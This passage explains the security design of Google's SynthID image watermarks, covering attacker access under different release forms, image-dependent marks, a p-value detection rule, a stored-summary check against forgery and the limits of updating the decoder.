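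Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove or forge marks, alter the hidden information, steal the models or discover secret keys. They think an attacker's chances depend mainly on access, and they single out matched pairs of original and marked pictures as a great help to her. That makes the form of release important:

| Form of release | What outsiders can obtain | Effect on security |
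|---|---|---|
| Google runs the encoder and decoder | Marked pictures, and the detector's answers if Google allows it | Fewest openings for attack |
| Other companies use both as a service | Matched pairs, and possibly secrets | More openings, so Google must tell customers' marks apart |
| Anyone can download the encoder or decoder | Weights and unlimited tests | Removal is easy, so preventing forgery matters more |

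Publishing one model can also make related private models easier to attack. If Google published one model from the SynthID family, attackers could use it as a surrogate for the ones it kept private.

Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. Because Google keeps the system closed, they aim to make black-box attacks impractical on a large scale, which is easier than stopping a determined attacker who has the weights. They still test with white-box attacks, reasoning that a system that resists those should also resist weaker attackers. This seems a sensible way to rely on secrecy, because their tests don't assume it will hold.

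They also make each mark depend on the picture, as PADL's developers do and for much the same reason, and train the system so that a mark copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. The same prompt and random seed should always produce the same marked picture, because otherwise an attacker could generate the picture repeatedly and compare the marks. Pictures that are similar but not identical should get different marks.

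To decide whether a picture carries a mark, Google can compare the decoder's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A rule that flags only pictures with p below 0.001 will wrongly flag at most one ordinary picture in a thousand. Like Apple's one in a trillion, this limit applies only to accidental matches. It does not cover a picture that somebody has computed to get a high score, because such a picture is not a random draw from ordinary pictures.

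Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check against forgery, similar to Apple's. Google could store a short numerical summary of each picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored summary. A forger who puts a perfect watermark on a genuine photograph would then fail, because Google never generated that photograph. But storage costs money and false matches increase as the database grows, so Google might have to delete older summaries.

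Google can update the decoder at any time to deal with a new attack, but it cannot change the marks in pictures already in circulation, just as an artist cannot change the cloak on a work that someone has downloaded. If attackers learn to forge an old encoder's marks, a new encoder will not stop them as long as the decoder still accepts the old marks. If Google made the decoder reject those marks, the decoder would no longer recognise the genuine pictures that carry them.
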